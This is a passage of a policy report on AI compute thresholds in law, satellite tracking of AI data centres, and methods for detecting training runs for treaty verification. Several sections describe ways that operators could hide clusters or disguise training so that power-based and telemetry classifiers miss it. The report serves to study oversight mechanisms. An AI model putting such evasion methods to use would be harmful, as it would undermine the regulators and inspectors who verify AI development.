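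These judgements are imperfect evidence because companies make them about their own products, often as a precaution when they cannot rule out a danger, and the definitions change. They are still more informative than benchmark scores, since companies act on them to their own disadvantage, for example by restricting who may use a model.

The difficulty is that the companies that publish these determinations no longer publish training compute. Neither the developers nor Epoch AI appear to have released a figure for any closed frontier model of 2026. The models with known compute mostly come from developers that publish no comparable determination, such as DeepSeek. Using the European line of 10^25, and counting a model as dangerous if its developer put it at High or Critical, or could not rule out CB-1, the few models with both facts fall as follows:

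| | Developer judged it dangerous | Developer judged it not dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP | No model with known compute | Llama 3.1 405B (3.8 × 10^25); GPT-4.5 (a few times 10^26, by outside estimates) |
| Below 10^25 FLOP | No model with known compute | gpt-oss-120b (8 × 10^24 at most) |

Meta published the compute figure for Llama 3.1 405B and reported that the model gave volunteers no significant help in tests on cyberattacks and on planning chemical or biological attacks. OpenAI rated GPT-4.5 Medium overall, which was then the level between Low and High in its framework. Mertens and colleagues used 10^27.6 FLOP for this model, about ten times other outside estimates, but even the lower figures are far above the European threshold. For gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model released in August 2025, OpenAI reported 2.1 million hours on H100 chips, which gives the upper limit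 in the table if every chip ran at full speed. If larger models generated some of the training data, the total under the European rules would be higher. OpenAI also fine-tuned the model to be as harmful as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and concluded that even this version did not reach High.

Nobody outside the companies can calculate what share of the dangerous models the thresholds caught, because that share depends entirely on the left-hand column of the table, which is empty. GPT-6 Astra is very probably above 10^25 FLOP, but this is an inference from the fact that OpenAI had already passed that figure in 2023. The AI Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk. A complete list would let outsiders tell whether closed models are above or below the threshold, even if their developers kept the exact totals private.

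The right-hand column does support the narrower finding that many models above the line are harmless by their developers' standards. By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above 10^25 FLOP, and developers had treated very few models, including Claude Opus 4, as possibly dangerous. Perhaps one in ten models above the line, or fewer, would have belonged in the left-hand column then. The proportion has probably risen since, because OpenAI now routinely rates its leading models High.

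OpenAI's ratings are also evidence against measuring danger by the size of a training run. The company rated GPT-4.5, its largest known run, as Medium in February 2025. Six months later it treated GPT-5 as High, although Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 had probably used less training compute. OpenAI revised its rating framework in between, which may explain part of the difference. But a regulator who ranked the two models by FLOP would have examined GPT-4.5, the lower-rated model, more closely. The European threshold of 10^25 FLOP might still have covered both, because GPT-5 could have used far less compute than GPT-4.5 and remained above it.

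### Harm below the line

*Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026), by a researcher at the RAND Corporation, examines the danger from models below the legal compute thresholds. Puri downloaded benchmark results for over 5,000 open-weight language models and measured how large a model had to be to reach a given average score on six tests. The size needed to score 35 per cent fell about tenfold in a year. The best model on the leaderboard scored 52 per cent, so this finding concerns middling performance.

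He then estimated how much compute it would take to run harmful campaigns with small models. He divided historical cases, such as automated disinformation around the Brexit referendum and a business email scam, into the pieces of text, images and audio that a model would have to generate, and measured the computation for each piece on an Nvidia V100, a chip from 2017. Ten such chips, available second-hand for some thousands of dollars, would be enough for every campaign he studied. Typical business and academic uses of AI, such as training recommendation systems, needed more compute than the campaigns did. A government that lowered its compute limits far enough to stop the campaigns would therefore stop much ordinary work first.

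The study defines a low-compute model as one with fewer than 30 billion parameters, whereas the laws count training compute. By the formula, training a 30-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP, and reaching the European threshold of 10^25 would take about 56 trillion tokens. Most of these low-compute models would therefore fall below the European threshold, and all of them would fall below the American ones.

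This evidence is limited in two ways. Puri concedes that nobody has fully proved that models of this size can carry out the campaigns, and part of his evidence concerns Claude 3.5, a larger closed model. He extends those results to small models because some of them now rank higher in a popular comparison. The harms also mostly differ from those the thresholds target. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. Fraud and faked images can do enormous damage in total without producing such an incident. The study is therefore strong evidence that compute thresholds leave many AI harms untouched, but only weak evidence that they miss the catastrophic ones.

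Biological models are a better test, because they could contribute to the kind of harm that thresholds were meant to prevent. Models trained on proteins or DNA can predict and design biological sequences, which is useful in medicine and could in principle be useful to an attacker. They also take far less compute to train than leading language models. ESM3, a protein model that the company EvolutionaryScale released in 2024, took about 10^24 FLOP. That is ten times the threshold for biological models in Executive Order 14110 and a tenth of the European threshold for systemic risk. As a precaution, the company removed some data on viruses and toxins before training the open version. The order was the only one of these rules with a separate, lower threshold for biological models, and it has since lapsed. Even among biological models, compute is a poor guide to danger, since a model's usefulness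 to an attacker depends heavily on which organisms its training data covers.

### The defence that a threshold is only a first filter

Sara Hooker, who led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, made the best-known case against thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relation between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly, that policymakers overestimate how well anyone can predict which abilities appear at which scale, and that thresholds as governments had written them were likely to fail. If governments used them at all, she wanted thresholds that adjust to the distribution of new models, and measures of risk that combine compute with other evidence. Later events have supported much of her argument. Reasoning models, distillation and the growing share of compute used outside the main training run have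 all weakened the connection between training FLOP and ability, while the fixed thresholds have stayed the same.

Defenders of compute thresholds reply that they were meant to select models for closer examination, not to measure risk. Heim and Koessler, in *Training Compute Thresholds*, wanted regulators to use a threshold as an initial filter and leave decisions about safeguards to the closer examination. Pistillo and colleagues likewise call it "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny" and add that it needs a mechanism for updating. After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom asked a group of academics for advice. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which they wrote in response, took a similar position. It called thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and said governments should be able to replace the metric itself as well as the number.

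This defence answers some of the evidence against thresholds. When a filter selects Llama 3.1 405B or GPT-4.5, the developer does some testing and paperwork, and the examination finds little to worry about. Under the AI Act, the developer can also contest the presumption. The filter may still be worth having if only one model in ten above the threshold is dangerous. Events at OpenAI in 2026 also favour using an early signal. OpenAI said on 7 August that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It confirmed the rating on 1 September, when the model was days from release, so a rule triggered by the rating would have applied very late.

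Nobody examines models below the threshold, so the defence of thresholds as a filter depends on dangerous models there being rare, and on regulators lowering or replacing the number as methods improve. Half of the table is empty, so it doesn't show whether such models are rare. Regulators' record on updating the number is poor. The European threshold dates from the 2023 negotiations, most proposals have been to raise it, and in early 2026 the Commission gave lower priority to the criteria that could catch a model below it. California's law does require a state department to recommend changes to its definitions every year, starting by January 2027.

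Updating a threshold well is also hard, because regulators need some measure of models' abilities to base the new number on. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) suggest adjusting the threshold whenever a model reaches a known level of performance with less compute than before. To support a worldwide pause on dangerous training, they would also add a large safety margin, since tests of ability are imprecise. Their rule would lower the threshold over time. After ten years it might be so low that ordinary university research crossed it, and it would no longer single out dangerous models.

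### Regulating companies instead of models

Some critics of compute thresholds would instead regulate the companies that build frontier AI. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed that the law apply to companies above a certain size, measured for example by annual spending on AI research and development. These companies would have duties about how they manage risk across everything they do, including models they use internally and never release.

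The idea addresses several of the problems above. A company that spends billions of dollars a year on AI research meets the threshold whether the money goes into pre-training, reinforcement learning or generating data, so changes in method matter much less. Auditors already examine companies' spending and revenue, whereas nobody audits a FLOP total. Small companies know they are exempt without estimating anything.

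A rule based on company size can also miss dangerous models, because a model's capability may not depend on the size of the company that trained it. A small firm or university could produce a dangerous biological model that falls below both the company-size threshold and a high FLOP threshold. Revenue is a weaker measure than research spending, because a well-funded laboratory with no product can train a very large model while earning almost no revenue. Large companies might also move risky work into separate firms, which is why SB 53 adds affiliates' revenue to the developer's.

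California and New York have in effect combined the two approaches, since a developer has the heaviest duties only if it has trained a model above 10^26 FLOP and also earns more than $500 million a year. Requiring both keeps the laws narrow and spares start-ups, but it also means that a dangerous model escapes the strictest rules if its developer fails either test. Companies like OpenAI easily meet the revenue test, so compute still decides whether the duties apply to them. The duties apply once a company has trained one model above the threshold, and after that the exact compute used for each later model matters much less than it does in Europe.

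## Can the data centres that train large models be seen from outside?

A government that doubts a developer's reported compute total, or wants to check on a foreign rival, must first find the hardware. Sastry and colleagues expected the largest clusters to be easy to find because they cost up to several billion dollars, cover the area of several football fields, and need building permits and a large allocation of power.

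### From cooling equipment to a count of chips

Almost all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, which the operator has to remove from the building. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, analysts can tell a modern AI data centre from a warehouse or factory by its combination of cooling units with large fans around the building or on its roof, a row of diesel backup generators beside it, and an electrical substation nearby.

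American data-centre operators normally need an air-quality permit for their diesel generators, and the application lists how many there will be and how powerful they are. Operators used to install enough generators to cover a site's peak power, so the generators' combined power was a good guide to the site's size, but operators increasingly install fewer at the largest sites. Company announcements and records of chip sales help to supply the missing information.

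Epoch AI's analysts measure the cooling units on a satellite image and estimate how much heat each can remove, using a statistical model that they fitted to the specifications of hundreds of products. They then convert heat into power, and power into chips:

IT power = heat removed per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Number of chips = IT power ÷ power per chip, including its share of the server, network and storage

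IT power is what the computing equipment draws, without cooling and lighting. A server with eight H100s draws 10.2 kilowatts (kW), or 1.275 kW per chip, and Epoch AI adds 14 per cent for networking and storage. A site with 100 megawatts (MW) of IT power could therefore run about 69,000 H100s. If Epoch AI's analysts don't know which chips are inside, they assume that the owner installed the chips it bought about three months earlier.

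Epoch AI's analysts counted seven cooling towers with two fans each at a Google site in Omaha, Nebraska, and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. The water flow in a permit document corresponds to about 212 MW. Across the sites where they had another figure for comparison, their cooling model gave between 77 and 118 per cent of that figure, but they had adjusted the model using those same figures, so it may do worse elsewhere. They estimate that the error is a factor of 1.4 or less in 80 per cent of cases. They also once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and got 1.5 gigawatts (GW), far too much for a building of its size.

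The last step, estimating computing capacity from power, can add more error. Epoch AI expresses capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same total rated speed. By its estimates, the American site Colossus 2 uses about 0.84 kW per H100-equivalent, while a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia uses about 2.1 kW. An analyst who guessed the wrong kind of chip could therefore misjudge capacity by a factor of 2.5, even with a perfect estimate of power.

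### How large a cluster a threshold implies

A developer that wants to carry out 10^26 FLOP, the American threshold, in 90 days (7.8 million seconds) needs a cluster that performs 1.3 × 10^19 operations per second. An H100 is rated at 10^15 operations per second, and at 35 per cent of that speed it performs 3.5 × 10^14. The developer therefore needs about 37,000 H100s, whose servers draw 47 MW. Carrying out 10^25 FLOP, the European threshold for systemic risk, in the same time takes about 3,700 chips and 5 MW.

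With Epoch AI's allowances for networking, storage, cooling and other losses, the whole site would need 64 to 75 MW for the larger run and 6 to 7.5 MW for the smaller one. A developer could use less power by training more slowly. Over a full year, 10^26 FLOP takes about 9,000 H100s, whose servers draw under 12 MW.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, conclude that analysts can reliably find data centres above about 10 MW in satellite images if nobody is hiding them. They rely largely on a program by Joshua Clymer that classifies buildings in satellite images. It recognised every facility above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. This is a single study with very few small sites, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that more effort might reveal smaller facilities.

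Cooling is a physical reason to expect a limit of about that size. Operators find cooling towers economical only above 5 to 10 MW. A facility with 10,000 H100s fits in about 2,000 square metres, and only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a tower on such a small building stands out. Smaller clusters use the same cooling equipment as neighbouring buildings. The table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's descriptions with the arithmetic above. The counts, which come mostly from a 2023 study by Pilz and Heim, include ordinary data centres and probably miss many in China.

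| H100s | Power for servers | FLOP in 90 days | Cooling visible from outside | Data centres at least this large, worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 130 MW | 2.7 × 10^26 | Large plant | About 140 above 100 MW |
| 10,000 | 13 MW | 2.7 × 10^25 | Cooling towers or large chillers | 335 to 1,325 above 10 MW |
| 1,000 | 1.3 MW | 2.7 × 10^24 | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | Between 1,325 and 30,000 |
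| 100 | 0.13 MW | 2.7 × 10^23 | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW |

Analysts can therefore easily find a cluster built for a 90-day run at the American threshold, but one built for a run at the European threshold is probably too small. Better training methods also reduce the size of the cluster a dangerous run needs. If the compute needed falls at the standard rate of 3-fold a year, a cluster that analysts can easily find would shrink within two years to one they would probably miss. Better chips shrink it further. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* puts the improvement in performance per watt at about 1.6-fold a year. On the mix of chips at Colossus 2, the IT power for the 10^26 run would be about 31 MW, compared with 53 MW on H100s.

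Many developers rent part of a large site or use one they already have instead of building a cluster for a single run. Such a site is easy to find, but finding it reveals little about any particular run. Colossus 2 could perform 10^26 FLOP in about two days if all of it ran at 35 per cent of rated speed.

### What open-source trackers have found

When Sastry and colleagues wrote in 2024, the claim that outsiders could find large clusters rested mostly on reasoning about the clusters' size. Researchers have since tried to find them. Pilz and colleagues (2025) compiled a dataset of about 500 AI supercomputers, which forms the basis of Epoch AI's database of GPU clusters. Tech Jacks Solutions, a trade site, relays Epoch AI's caveat that the database covers an estimated 10 to 20 per cent of the performance of the world's clusters. The data helped to show that a few large sites hold most of the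 world's AI computing capacity, which Barnett says makes tracking much easier.

In November 2025, Epoch AI started a second database that tracks large sites through satellite images and permits. According to its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, the "massive chillers" at these sites are hard to hide. The facilities Epoch AI first identified housed about 15 per cent of the world's leading AI chips, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. By September 2026, the database covered 86 sites and an estimated 44 per cent of global AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. On 3 December the estimate was 46 per cent, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 30 to 79 per cent. The interval is wide partly because nobody knows exactly how much AI compute exists.

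With its latest update, the Epoch AI database covers 99 sites with a combined 15.7 GW of IT power. The largest is Colossus 2, the SpaceXAI site owned by Elon Musk's company in Memphis, Tennessee, at 1,246 MW. Amazon's site for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, is second at 1,037 MW, and the OpenAI site at Abilene, Texas, is third at 824 MW. A ranking of the largest sites can go out of date in less than a week. Three days earlier, Epoch AI had listed Colossus 2 at 946 MW, behind New Carlisle. A new building may have begun operating, or the analysts may have revised an estimate.

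Coverage tripled in about a year, which suggests that nobody had yet examined most of the sites missing from the first version. The analysts have also found sites by looking through images. When they knew only that Amazon was building somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched images of the county for freshly cleared land and recognised the buildings, which resembled those at an Amazon site in Indiana. While studying a Meta site in Ohio, they came across Amazon and Microsoft sites nearby.

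Even so, Epoch AI usually starts from a news report, a company announcement or another database, so its record shows how well outsiders can find and measure data centres whose owners make little effort to hide them. The claim that large clusters are detectable has held for such sites above about 10 MW. Epoch AI warns that smaller sites, which it puts at under 100 MW, may together hold a significant share of AI compute.

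Cooling equipment usually makes a data centre recognisable from outside, but Amazon's standard building has no obvious external fans, yet can hold tens of thousands of the company's own AI chips. Epoch AI's cooling model doesn't cover this design, which Epoch AI expects to become less practical as chips produce more heat in less space. Independent checks on Epoch AI's estimates are scarce. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that the research firm SemiAnalysis has a comparable model but sells it to companies, and that Epoch AI's published method doesn't explain in detail how to analyse the images.

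### How much of China's compute is visible

Outsiders can follow some Chinese sites almost building by building. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* dates the start of land clearing at a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia to October 2023. The analysts judged that the first building was operating by June 2025, partly because its cooling-tower fans left coloured streaks in a satellite image. A satellite records each colour at a slightly different moment, so a moving fan leaves streaks, and a spinning fan suggests that there is heat to remove. In May 2026 they concluded from the fans and the cars parked outside that another building was operating. By August they estimated that the campus held 81,000 H100-equivalents on 170 MW.

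The power estimate has some independent support. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, a Spanish news article, reports that Epoch AI's analysts calculated 286 MW for four buildings, one of which was not yet operating. They compared this with figures for the substation (304 MW) and the backup generators (230 MW). The number of chips is less certain, because the analysts inferred it from Huawei's sales.

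Huawei had publicly announced the Horinger campus, so nobody was trying to conceal that site either. At another site in Inner Mongolia, Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* estimates 123,000 H100-equivalents but says only that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, "possibly" owns and uses the chips. Permits and other public documents are also harder to find in some countries, which makes a site's future size there harder to predict.

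The size of China's total stock of AI computing power is much more uncertain. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* tried to count every chip that Chinese companies had bought, smuggled, made or rented abroad, and got about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. A separate estimate, based on how much compute Chinese models need, gave nearly the same number. ChinaTalk considers its figure reliable only to within an order of magnitude, mainly because of smuggling and remote access. The two Inner Mongolian sites together hold about 7 per cent of that total. Analysts can find a large Chinese site and estimate its power, but they can't tell from the known sites how much they have missed.

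### Could a state hide a cluster?

Sastry and colleagues conceded that owners might hide clusters. Underground data centres already existed, but Sastry and colleagues noted that nobody had yet shown that one could hold an AI supercomputer.

A later paper, *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026), compares places where a state might hide a training run on the equivalent of 100,000 H100s. An undersea cluster is technically possible, but large runs need constant hands-on maintenance, which is extremely difficult underwater, and satellites would probably reveal the construction. An underground site would be much easier to maintain, and its builders could disguise the digging as mining or civil works. An ordinary industrial building would be the easiest to set up, since chips could arrive in normal shipments and staff could come and go unnoticed, but once finished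 it might be easier to find than an undersea site.

A high, steady power load day and night can be a sign of a data centre, but some factories, large cold stores and cryptocurrency mines also draw one. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites with a combined capacity of about 10,275 MW. Their average of 75 MW is about what a site would need for a 90-day training run of 10^26 FLOP. A state could also power a data centre without using the grid. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to a few hundred megawatts of electricity, and 100,000 H100s need about 130 MW.

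*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests that investigators could also use infrared images, which can reveal waste heat, as well as customs records and electricity grid data, which a rival might have to obtain by spying. Spies and whistleblowers could also help, because a large project needs many people. All of these methods work less well for smaller facilities.

Records of chip sales set only a loose upper limit on how many chips a state could hide. Epoch AI traced about 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for. If those chips are as fast as an H100, the training run of 10^26 FLOP would need less than 4 per cent of them.

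They conclude that nobody can fully rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the larger ones would be difficult to hide. They give no probability of discovery because it depends on what intelligence agencies can detect by combining their methods, and little of that is public. They also say that active concealment has not been studied enough. The claim that outsiders can detect a large cluster that a state wants to hide is therefore untested. Testing it would require knowing how many such clusters exist, including any that nobody has found.

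An international agreement would make the problem harder, because each government would have to convince its rivals that it had no hidden cluster. Barnett notes that states may keep AI chips in military data centres that they won't open to inspectors, and that a state expecting a ban might stockpile chips. If governments tracked every new chip from the factory, they would need to search only for those sold before tracking began. A hidden cluster could no longer grow, but its owner could still train more capable models on the same chips as training methods improved.

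## Can an outsider tell that a training run is taking place?

An analyst who has found a data centre and estimated its power knows roughly how much computing it could do, but not what it is doing. To find that out, someone has to examine the chips, read the operators' records, or measure signals such as the current the chips draw. In training, the chips run data forward through the model, run the error backwards, update the parameters, and repeat the cycle in step with one another about once a second. Inference has only the forward part, and requests arrive irregularly. An outsider could use these differences to detect training, but an operator can try to disguise them.

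### Shavit's scheme, step by step

Shavit's scheme would rely on evidence kept by each data-centre chip, which an inspector could check weeks or months later, rather than on outward signs of training. He assumed that a developer would break the rules only if it could still appear to be following them.

The evidence comes from the slice of the model's parameters that each chip holds in memory during training. This slice changes with every update. At random moments, the chip's firmware (its built-in control software) would pause the chip, copy the slice to ordinary storage and compute a hash, a short string of digits derived from the data. In practice nobody can find different data that give the same hash. The hash would stay on the chip or go to a server the inspector trusts, while the developer would keep the copy. The moments have to be random because a developer who knew when the next copy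 was due could load a harmless model just beforehand.

One slice reveals little by itself, so the developer would also store a transcript of every run, containing its settings, its training data in order, and full copies of the model saved at intervals. The developer would have to produce the matching transcript for each hash that an inspector found. The inspector would pick some pairs of consecutive saved copies, repeat only the training between them, and check that the result came close to the later copy. It would not match exactly, because the hardware introduces small random errors. The checks would run on a cluster that both sides trust and that is not connected to other networks, so the inspector would never see the data. From a genuine transcript, the inspector could tell how much compute the run took, and could also test the finished model on the same cluster.

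The inspector would not need to open every chip. If a share q of the owner's chips hold an incriminating hash, and the inspector wants to find at least one with probability p, the number of chips to inspect at random is:

s = log(1 − p) ÷ log(1 − q)

Suppose a company owns 100,000 H100s and secretly carries out 10^25 FLOP in 30 days, which takes about 3,800 chips running at full speed. If each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, 95 per cent of those chips will have saved at least one, so about 3.6 per cent of the company's chips will hold a snapshot from the run. For a 90 per cent chance of catching the company, the inspector must inspect about 63 chips every 30 days, or roughly 770 a year. A run the size of GPT-3 would take about 24,300 inspections a year, because it uses so few of the company's chips. A snapshot proves only how much training had happened by the time the chip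 took it, so these figures apply to runs that use at least twice the permitted compute.

Shavit also estimated how many inspectors it would take to detect training runs of 10^25 FLOP anywhere in the world. With 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, about 232,000 inspections a year would be needed. At 1,000 inspections per inspector, that is 232 people, fewer than the 280 inspectors the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. But the estimate keeps the size of the forbidden run fixed. If the compute needed for a given capability falls 3-fold a year, catching the same capability two years later means detecting runs nine times smaller, which would take about 2,100 inspectors. Shavit expected this growth, but thought that runs near the frontier would stay easy to catch.

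### Which parts of the scheme exist

By 2023, some chips already accepted only firmware signed by their maker, and Nvidia had used such firmware to limit cryptocurrency mining on some of its graphics processors. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a study of how companies that rent out computing power could help regulators, adds that the H100 has a protected mode in which a customer could in principle prove facts about a computation without revealing the rest. Neither feature logs a model's parameters. Firmware that did so would have to identify which part of memory holds them and detect whether the chip is training a neural network at all. Shavit had no reliable way to tell training from other heavy computation, such as climate modelling. He concluded that some chips would have to be exempt, and that the guarantee would then cover only the chips that an owner let the inspector monitor.

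Checking transcripts is harder still. In 2021, researchers had proposed a similar check, called "proof of learning", to let developers prove that a model was theirs. Others then showed how to forge transcripts that pass it. Shavit's version has to withstand a stronger forger, because the developer knows the true transcript and might pay for twice the compute to hide a run. He defined what a secure method must achieve and left the search for one to later work. In April 2026, Ansari still placed cryptographic proof of training among the least mature of the 20 mechanisms he surveyed.

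One of Shavit's ideas for preventing forgery was to have the chip log a hash of the training data and settings before training starts, which would commit developers to them. He could not see how to extend this to reinforcement learning, where the training data include the model's own attempts and so do not all exist in advance. This gap matters more now than it did in 2023, because reinforcement learning takes up much of the compute in some frontier runs.

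The scheme also needs a directory that lists each chip's owner by serial number. Epoch AI's tally of company holdings is much less detailed. The scheme has not been tested as a whole. No government has asked for it, and even if one did, nobody has a secure way to check transcripts.

### Where the 95 per cent figure comes from

A less intrusive approach is workload classification, in which a program infers what a chip is doing from its power draw, memory use and similar readings. Policy papers usually quote an accuracy of 95 per cent, based on data from the MIT Supercloud, a university computing cluster. Ansari's survey describes this as the accuracy of identifying AI training, but the original experiment did not test that.

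*The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes the data. The team ran 3,430 jobs on Nvidia V100 chips, labelled each by hand, and recorded readings such as utilisation, temperature and power. Every job was AI training. Most of the models processed images, and only 361 jobs used language models, of which there were two, both small by current standards. The challenge was to identify which known neural network a chip was training.

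*An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques* (Weiss, McDonald and colleagues, 2022) is the source of the 95 per cent figure. The researchers divided each recording into windows, took the average or the spread of the readings in each window, and gave the results to standard classification programs. The data contained no inference or scientific computing, so the programs never had to separate training from anything else. The researchers split 19,481 chip recordings at random into training and test sets. Many jobs used several chips, so recordings of one job may have ended up in both sets, which would make the task easier.

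*Governing Through the Cloud* reported the figure more carefully, as accuracy at telling AI workloads apart across ten model designs. It warned that researchers had mostly created the workloads themselves, on few kinds of hardware, and that even a 5 per cent error rate might be too high in practice. If a cloud company ran 1,000 large jobs, ten of them frontier training runs, a classifier that erred 5 per cent of the time would flag nine or ten of those runs along with about 50 other jobs.

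### Tests on modern chips

Ansari wrote that nobody had systematically tested workload classification against deliberate evasion. Four papers did so in the following seven months, and all of them tried to distinguish training from other workloads.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, taken once a second. They ran 162 workloads, including language-model inference, cryptocurrency mining, graphics and scientific simulation, on nine types of chip. Their classifier separated training from everything else with 98.2 per cent accuracy and wrongly flagged about 3 per cent of the other work as training.

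They then spent five rounds inventing ways to disguise training and retraining the classifier to catch them. To test it on unfamiliar tricks, they left one family of tricks at a time out of the classifier's training data and measured its accuracy on that family. Average accuracy stayed above 92 per cent, but it fell below 90 per cent for five of the 20 families and to 43 per cent on the hardest. There is a physical limit to disguise, because the backward part of training takes about twice as many operations as the forward part and uses correspondingly more energy.

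The method works only if the readings are genuine. A cloud company that suspects a customer can rely on its readings, because the customer controls only its own software. If the suspect owns the chips, it could forge the readings or replay old ones. Rahman and Tajdari concede that their result would then depend on tamper-proof hardware, which does not yet protect these readings.

For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and made five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other workloads. Their classifier told training, inference and non-AI work apart with 97 per cent accuracy, including on models it had not seen. The clearest sign of training was a brief dip in power when the chip updated the parameters, which happens because memory speed limits that step.

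The most effective evasion mixed ordinary inference with low-rank adaptation, a kind of fine-tuning that changes only a small set of added parameters. The classifier caught 48 to 88 per cent of recordings of this evasion when it had not been trained on examples of it. Adding a rule to detect the power dip raised this to at least 98 per cent. The four evasions tested slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent, so a developer in a hurry would have reason to avoid them.

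In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) trained a program only on an H200's permitted work and had it flag anything else, so it needed no examples of cheating. It flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second windows that contained training, disguised or not. It also caught all 188 episodes in which training briefly alternated with permitted inference, and usually did so within three seconds.

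The program raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is far too few to establish a rate, but if that rate held, 10,000 chips would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day. An inspector could wait to act until many chips set off alarms together.

The weak point is the recording of permitted work that the program learns from. If the operator secretly trains a model during the recording, the program treats training as normal. In one test, adding about a minute and a half of training to 28 minutes of recordings that Kimpson used to set the alarm level made the program miss one kind of hidden training completely. The program also raised no alarm on permitted work, so the inspector would have no sign that anything was wrong. To trust the monitor, an inspector must already be sure what the chips were running during the recording, which is the kind of fact the monitor is supposed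 to establish.

Putting a probe on every chip would also be a large undertaking. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) asked whether one meter for a whole facility would be enough. During training, thousands of chips compute and exchange results in step, so the facility's power use rises and falls about once a second. The researchers' program follows that rhythm even when it drifts. In simulations, it detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with a 1 per cent false alarm rate. The meter needs to take only two readings a second.

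An operator could blur the rhythm by varying the amount of work in each cycle. The strongest version hid training in 73 per cent of the five-minute windows, but the program still caught 87 per cent of such runs when it combined a whole day's evidence. In a small experiment, varying the work also meant that the model needed 93 per cent more compute to reach the same loss. A cheaper disguise might be a large battery or similar store that smooths the power before it reaches the meter. Operators may install such equipment anyway to protect the electricity grid, and the inspector would then have to move the meter closer to the chips.

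| Study | Measurement | Hardware | Result without disguise | Result against the hardest disguise tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Chip's own readings | Nine chip types, up to eight chips at once | 98.2% accuracy | 43% accuracy |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current into the chip | One H200 | 97% accuracy | 48–88% detected, or at least 98% with the extra rule |
| Kimpson | Current, compared with permitted work | One H200 | At least 99.9% of windows flagged | None detected in some tests with a corrupted recording |
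| Kimpson and colleagues | Power of a whole facility | Simulation | At least 96% of runs detected | 87% of runs detected within a day |

These are good results for a field that had almost no evidence of this kind a year earlier. But the largest real test used eight chips, while a 90-day run at the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP needs about 37,000 H100s. The facility study covers the right scale, but its authors had to devise their own model of inference power and have not checked it against measurements. Detection has worked only when the developer made little effort to hide the run or an inspector controlled the sensor and the recordings.

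None of the four papers lists reinforcement learning among the workloads it tested. Much of a reinforcement learning run consists of generating attempted answers, which is the same computation as inference and can run on different chips from the ones that update the parameters. A classifier that judges one chip at a time might label most of such a run as inference.

Detecting a training run also doesn't show how large it is. A site might have permission to fine-tune small models, and a meter that detects training cannot easily distinguish a permitted run from a forbidden one. *Governing Through the Cloud* proposes compute accounting, in which the cloud company estimates a customer's total compute from the chips used and the hours they ran, much as the Commission's guidelines let developers do for their own models. The company can then put an upper limit on the size of any single run without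 inspecting the customer's code, and it already collects most of the necessary data for billing purposes.

### What cloud companies had to report

Cloud companies are well placed to notice large runs, since few customers rent tens of thousands of connected chips. Interviews with six commercial providers, large and small, for the 2024 study showed that providers often already collect the readings a classifier would need.

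Executive Order 14110 made some use of this position by telling companies to report the existence and location of any cluster that had fast internal networking and could perform more than 10^20 operations per second, which is about 100,000 H100s at their rated speed. Running at 35 per cent of its rated speed, a cluster at that threshold could carry out 10^26 FLOP in about 33 days, so a developer willing to take 90 days could use a cluster well below the threshold. The study acknowledged that the rule would miss some clusters capable of frontier training.

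The order also required American cloud companies to tell the Department of Commerce when a foreign customer used their services to train a frontier model. In early 2024, Commerce proposed that these companies and their foreign resellers verify the identity of all foreign customers, not only those training large models. A presidential advisory committee on telecommunications had already criticised such broad checks as ineffective against cyberattacks, bad for privacy and harmful to American providers. In September 2024, the department also proposed regular reports from the developers of large models and the owners of large clusters. It had finalised neither proposal when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) judged that work on customer checks and workload monitoring was moving too slowly to keep up with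 new ways of splitting a training run.

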